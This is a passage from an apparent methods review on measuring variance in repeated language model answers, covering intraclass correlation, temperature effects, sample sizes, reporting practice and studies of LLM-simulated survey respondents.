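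The first experiment used an artificial task in which some questions had fixed answers and others got a new random answer each time. The first digit of a question indicated its type. After training, a small model followed an inserted answer to a fixed question, whether or not it was correct, and ignored inserted answers to random questions. This resembles telling account D from account U, but the model had learned in training to tell the two types of question apart.

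The results on Wikipedia articles were much weaker. The researchers treated a smaller model's uncertainty about a word as a lack of knowledge if a larger model was confident about the same word. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.61 and 0.71 for Llama models. For one pair of models, removing the marker between the two copies of the passage reduced the score from 0.68 to 0.56. For Pythia models, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. How a model responds to an inserted answer therefore depends heavily on the presentation and the model.

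The position of the inserted text also matters. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed conversations with one of the model's earlier replies altered. The final outcome stayed the same at 57.6% of the positions tested, but 63.7% of the selected conversations with degraded performance had at least one position where an alteration helped, so a single insertion with no effect is weak evidence that earlier answers don't matter.

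### Separating version, wording, opening and answer

Answers can also vary because the experimenter used several model versions or wordings. If $v$ is the version, $w$ the wording and $z$ the opening, the variance of an answer $Y$ divides into four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(Y)={}&\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid v])+E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid v,w]\mid v)]\\&+E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid v,w,z]\mid v,w)]+E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid v,w,z)].\end{aligned}$$

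These are, in order, the differences between versions, between wordings of the same version, between openings from the same wording, and between answers from the same opening. Estimating all four requires at least two versions, two wordings per version, two openings per wording and two answers per opening, and preferably many more.

Suppose the parts are 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.14. With the version and wording fixed, $\rho$ is $0.06/0.20$, or 0.30. If the experimenter pools versions and wordings and groups answers only by opening, $\rho$ is $0.11/0.25$, or 0.44. The extra correlation comes from differences between versions and wordings, so it would be wrong to attribute it to personas that emerge in the reasoning.

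A design that leaves out a level of repetition cannot separate that level's variance from another's. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers who take one reply per prompt may mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) combined 1,000 complaints, 36 personas, rewrites by two models and six orders of the options. Because it scored each combination only once, its variance model cannot separate the interaction of all four factors from leftover noise. It does show how much wording can matter, since differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47.1% of the variance within complaints, while the average effect of the persona accounted for 0.04%.

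*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that changes in the model version can look like noise in data from a single period. They can also look like personas. If the experimenter collects all five answers from one opening on one day and moves to other openings the next, an unannounced update between the two days creates a difference between openings. Spreading each opening's answers over the whole study prevents this.

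According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more items, wordings and repeated answers reduces the error from those sources. But the effects of choosing a particular model or temperature remain until researchers try others, so the paper recommends reporting those effects separately.

### How many openings are enough

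When $\rho$ is near zero, the standard error of its estimate from $N$ openings with $n$ answers each is about

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N\,n(n-1)}}.$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a given $\rho$ at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs a standard error 2.8 times smaller than that $\rho$. For a $\rho$ of 0.1, the requirements are approximately:

| Answers per opening | Openings | Total answers |
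|---|---|---|
| 2 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 3 | 261 | 783 |
| 5 | 78 | 390 |
| 10 | 17 | 170 |

The formula can overstate the benefit of taking ten answers per opening instead of five, which raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. It assumes that $\rho$ is almost zero and ignores the risk of drawing an unrepresentative set of openings. Suppose 10% of openings lead to A 97% of the time and the rest lead to A 45% of the time, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.1. A sample of 17 openings has a one in six chance of including none of the unusual kind, in which case more answers per opening cannot reveal it. With 78 openings, the chance is below one in 3,000. For a persona that appears in only 1% of openings, even 200 openings have a 13% chance of missing it.

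*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* shows how using few prefixes limits precision. In one of its groups, the researchers drew eight continuations from each of 12 prefixes. Stopping immediately gave the right answer at every prefix, and continuing lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 28.1 to 71.9 points. Treating the 96 continuations as independent would have given an interval of about 40 to 60. The researchers also note that they chose the prefixes by how the original runs had ended, so the results can't show how common such losses are.

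The same caution applies when the groups are whole models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports intraclass correlations from 0.044 to 0.491 for three outcomes, but describes its variance estimates as indicative rather than precise because it has only six models.

### What temperature 0 hides

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so every fresh call gives the same reasoning and the same answer, apart from small numerical differences. A choice probability of 0.51 looks identical to one of 0.99, and only one opening appears. The data therefore can't be used to estimate the variance between openings or within them.

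Sampling the openings at temperature 1 but the choice at temperature 0 can be even more misleading. If half of the openings have $p=0.49$ and the other half $p=0.51$, the true $\rho$ is 0.0004. With the choice at temperature 0, repeating an opening always gives the same answer, so the estimate of $\rho$ is 1 and the experimenter would conclude that she had found two firm personas.

Temperature 0 also distorts the effect of wording. A rewording that moves a choice probability from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer, while one that moves it from 0.6 to 0.9 has no visible effect. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured sensitivity to wording at temperature 0 with 30 versions of each prompt, and sampling noise by asking each question with ten random seeds (starting numbers for the random draw). This distortion makes the two measurements hard to compare. The paper sensibly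 treats variation as undefined instead of zero when a model gives fewer than two valid replies, so repeated refusal doesn't look like perfect stability.

Some systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, an option with a probability of 0.05 may never appear, and repeated answers will vary less than the model's full probabilities imply.

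### What to report

A study of repeated language model answers should give readers the following information:

- The model version, the dates of the calls, and anything the service may have added, such as stored facts about the user.
- The full prompt, including every wording and order of options.
- What the grouped answers have in common, and whether any answer or hidden reasoning was in the context of a later one.
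- How the researchers obtained the openings, and whether they selected any by outcome.
- Where each prefix ends, with an example, and the results for at least one other cut.
- The number of openings and the number of answers per opening, as separate figures.
- The temperature and any other sampling settings, for both the openings and the choices.
- If the study uses token probabilities, which tokens count as each option and what temperature the probabilities refer to.
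- The number of refusals and invalid answers, and how the analysis treats them.
- The average choice probability, the variance between and within openings, and $\rho$, with intervals based on resampling openings.
- The number of As from each opening, so that other researchers can fit different mixtures to the same data.

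## What have studies with repeated language model answers measured?

Suchecki and Florès asked each question once per profile in their main study of synthetic survey respondents. A profile lists 31 facts about a real survey participant, including country, age and 21 personal values. In a smaller experiment, they asked GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions about each of 1,000 profiles, asking each question three times in separate calls. Each call contained one profile, one question and nothing from earlier calls, so each profile counts as one respondent.

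Each variance here is a fraction of the variance in real participants' answers to the same question. On this scale, GPT-5-mini's answers had a total variance of 0.616, of which 0.098 was variation between calls with the same profile. The intraclass correlation, averaged over the 15 questions, was 0.825. Repeating calls with the same profile makes it possible to separate differences between prompted profiles from differences between runs.

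### The human figure combines two things

When Suchecki and Florès predicted the participants' own answers from the same 31 facts, 0.808 of the variance remained unexplained. The model's 0.098 is 12% of that. But each participant answered only once, so the human figure includes both lasting differences between people with the same profile and variation in how each person would answer from one occasion to the next.

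If wavering makes up 10% of the variance in people's answers, people waver about as much as the model does between calls, and lasting differences between people with the same profile account for another 71%. If wavering makes up 30%, those lasting differences account for 51%. The model has nothing that corresponds to them, because its calls share only the profile, the question and the weights. Extra calls therefore can't recover them.

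Repeated calls also improve on the common shortcut of collecting one answer per profile and treating whatever a regression can't predict as randomness. For GPT-5-mini, the regression left 0.147 unexplained. Repeated calls, though made on a different sample, suggest that about two thirds of this was run-to-run variation. The rest may come from combinations of facts that the regression did not capture.

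### When are answers nearly deterministic?

The results for individual questions show that agreement and the intraclass correlation can point in opposite directions:

| Question | All three answers identical | Intraclass correlation | Variance between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 88.2% | 0.645 | 0.045 |
| Reducing income differences | 85.2% | 0.857 | 0.076 |
| Loyalty towards leaders | 60.9% | 0.781 | 0.263 |
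| Personal responsibility for climate change | 46.3% | 0.947 | 0.038 |

Interest in politics has the most identical answers and the lowest intraclass correlation. In the main study, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of profiles. Because answers differ so little between profiles, a few changed answers make up over a third of the variance. The climate question uses a scale from 0 to 10, so a move from 7 to 8 counts as a changed answer but adds little variance.

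Across all 15 questions, all three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases, and pairs of answers matched 70.5% of the time. These figures imply that exactly two answers matched in about 38% of cases and that all three differed in about 4%.

Three identical answers are weak evidence that a profile determines the answer. If every profile produced one answer with probability 0.83 and another with probability 0.17, three answers from the same profile would match 58% of the time, even though no profile determined its answer. After three identical answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a different answer is 63%. After 20, it is 14%.

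### Variation within a profile may still be a mixture

GPT-5-mini can write new hidden reasoning in each call, and each call in this experiment supplied one answer. For a fixed profile and question, the three answers are therefore single-shot answers.

The variance of 0.098 could come from differences in the reasoning, as in account D, or from the final draw, as in account U. More calls would not show how much comes from each. Measuring that would require at least two answers to the same question from the same saved reasoning. Moon, Kim and colleagues did not collect such answers in their study of noodle shoppers either.

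### Twenty questionnaires for each profile

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a 68-question survey about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. They described real employees to 37 language models, using 11 facts such as age, education and managerial position, and asked each model to answer the survey as that person. Most of the study used one completed survey per profile. To test stability, they sent 30 profiles 20 times each, and 31 models produced usable sets of repeated answers.

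The intraclass correlation, averaged over the survey's scales, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across models, with a median of 0.87. Differences between runs of the same profile therefore made up about 13% of the variance for the median model, 7% for the most consistent and 48% for the least consistent. None of the models was fully deterministic, since a model that gave the same answers in every run would score 1.

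A low correlation can mean that a model's answers vary a lot between runs or that they differ little between profiles, as with GPT-5-mini's interest in politics. For 23 of the models, the correlation was at least as high as a published value of 0.78 for people. People with the same 11 characteristics still differ in lasting ways, so these high correlations do not make the models better stand-ins for individuals.

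Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė concluded that one questionnaire per profile was enough for their main comparison. This is reasonable for averages, because the average answer to a question moved by only 0.05 points when they repeated the whole set of 30 profiles, compared with 0.26 points when they switched the survey from Lithuanian to English. But one questionnaire per profile could not have shown how much the answers vary when the same profile is repeated.

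The repeats also provided a baseline for judging small effects. The researchers changed one fact in each profile and divided the average shift in the answers by the standard deviation of the shifts. Run-to-run variation alone gives about 0.09 on this measure. Changing managerial position gave 1.07, education 0.70 and gender 0.17. For seven of the 37 models, the effect of gender was below the level expected from run-to-run variation.

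### What the twenty texts share

A model wrote all 68 answers in one text, and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. If a model's weights and arithmetic are fixed and it writes no reasoning, any variation in its first answer for a profile is randomness within a single context. The three calls to GPT-5-mini could not isolate this randomness.

Any link between the first answer and later ones would then be state dependence. Each model with a full set of repeats produced 600 questionnaires, so a researcher could look for this link by correlating the answers across the 20 runs of each profile. The intraclass correlation does not use this information.

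A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the surrounding text affects answers. For five models and 30 profiles, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared asking all 68 survey questions in one call with splitting them across three or 12 calls, repeating the profile in each call. If earlier questions and answers had no effect, splitting the survey would change the average answers only by chance.

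When the survey was split into three calls, the average standardised difference was between 0.24 and 0.35, depending on the model. With 12 calls, it reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Chance would produce a difference of about 0.15 in a paired comparison of 30 profiles, so the 68 answers are not independent draws from a fixed profile. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier questions or the earlier answers caused the shift, because splitting the survey removes both.

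### Equal averages, different combinations

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 models that write text with 14 *decision models*, which write nothing and return a probability for every point on a question's scale. It used the same survey and 100 of its profiles. A decision model may receive all 68 questions in one request, but it writes no answers that could influence later ones. The other questions in the request also seem to have little effect on its answers. When the survey was split into three requests for one decision model, 98% of its answers stayed the same after rounding.

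One request to a decision model gives the probabilities that a researcher would otherwise estimate from many repeated answers. According to these probabilities, the respondent accounted for only 2% to 30% of the variance in answers, depending on the model. But separate probabilities don't show which answers occur together, and neither do separate fresh calls about the sure money and the safe road.

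The survey provides a real example. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how closely each source matched the employees' answers to single questions, and how closely it matched the pattern of correlations between the 2,278 possible pairs of questions. In both cases, 1 is a perfect match:

| Source | Single questions | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 employees | 1.00 | 0.92 |
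| Independent draws from employees' answer frequencies | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Median of the 47 text-writing models | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Jev 1.13, the best decision model for correlations | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing text | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The independent draws match single questions almost perfectly but miss the correlations completely. The two versions of GPT-6 Luna also have nearly equal scores for single questions but very different scores for correlations. Of the 47 text-writing models, 33 matched the correlations better than any decision model did.

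### Where correlations between questions come from

The covariance between the answers to two questions, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, has two parts. If $x$ is the profile, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[Y_1\mid x],E[Y_2\mid x]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid x)\big].$$

The first part comes from differences between profiles. The second comes from anything else that links two answers for the same profile, such as shared reasoning or an earlier answer in the text. If a researcher draws each answer separately from a decision model's probabilities, the second part is zero.

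Without a profile, every request is the same, so the first part also disappears. Separately drawn answers are then uncorrelated on average, whatever the probabilities are. A model that writes all its answers in one text can still produce correlations, because its first answers can influence the later ones.

Even with profiles, the correlations depend on how the researcher turns probabilities into answers. Suppose half the profiles give a 0.8 chance of the safe option on both questions and the other half give a 0.2 chance. The correlation between the two questions is then 0.36 if she draws each answer at random using these probabilities, and 1 if she always takes the more likely answer.

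Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar trade-off when they used random draws instead of rounding. Every decision model scored between 0.83 and 0.96 on single questions, but every model's score for correlations was lower than with rounding, and for seven models it fell by more than half.

The 11 facts alone predict little of the employees' correlation pattern. A regression fitted to 163 other employees predicted answers from these facts. Its score for correlations was only 0.23 using rounded answers and 0.03 using random draws.

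Richer profiles can have the opposite effect. Suchecki and Florès also used a separate call for each question, so correlations between answers to different questions could come only from the profiles. The models' answers were still more strongly correlated than those of real people. On a measure that is 15 if the answers to all 15 questions are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated, the human participants scored 9.67, GPT-5-mini 5.31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.03. This is probably because the profiles listed personal values, and the same few values influenced the answers to many questions.

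Separate probabilities are only one possible reason why the decision models did worse on correlations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė caution that the two groups also differed in other ways. The decision models received the profiles in English and the questions in Lithuanian, whereas the text-writing models received everything in Lithuanian. The two groups also ran through different services, and most of the decision models were deterministic while the others sampled their answers. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. The comparison of the two versions of GPT-6 Luna has the same weakness, and the researchers could not confirm that both versions used the same weights.

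### One rewrite for each writing style

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, each complaint has only one rewrite per writing style from each of two models. Its "personas" are 36 writing styles that vary with a complainant's supposed age, education, income and location, rather than characters of the model that makes the decision. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrote the complaints, which concern financial companies, with instructions to keep the facts. Jev then gave each of the 72,000 rewrites a probability of compensation. The variance in these probabilities for the same complaint divides as follows:

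| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Effects of writing style found in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Differences between the two rewriting models | 47% |
| Particular combinations of complaint, style and rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and noise | 12% |

The 39% is hard to interpret because each complaint was rewritten only once in each style. Suppose one complaint gets an unusually high probability when GPT-4o-mini rewrites it in the style of a young person on a low income. Jev may be responding to that style as GPT-4o-mini writes it, or to a phrase that happened to appear in this one rewrite. The study can't separate these explanations, so writing style could account for anything from about 2% to about 41% of the variance. The paper attributes most of the 39% to paraphrase but acknowledges that the design cannot confirm this.

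The solution is to have the same model rewrite the same complaint in the same style a second time. Both versions should get unusually high probabilities if the style is responsible, but only one should if the cause is a chance phrase. The covariance between the two versions' probabilities would measure the effect of style, just as pairs of answers from one context measure $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. A random sample of combinations would be enough, without producing another 72,000 rewrites.

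The paper also compares how far apart Jev's probabilities were under different changes, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The average distance was 0.021 when the same text was scored twice and 0.058 when the options were in reverse order. Between two rewrites, which always came from different models, it was 0.091 when the styles matched and 0.092 when they differed. These last two figures suggest that style matters very little, but they would not reveal an effect specific to one model's version of a style, because that would increase both distances.

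Interpreting the paper's other measure of instability also requires repeated answers. When GPT-5-mini made the decisions, two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about compensation 6.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini's answers can vary between runs even when the text is identical, so some of these differences may not be due to style. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 3.8%. In a repeat check at temperature 0, its decisions on identical texts matched earlier ones 97.2% of the time. This check counted changes between any of three outcomes, but the 3.8% counts only changes to or from compensation, so subtracting the check's 2.8% mismatch rate from it would not isolate the effect of style. A direct estimate would require at least two decisions on each text, scored for compensation alone.
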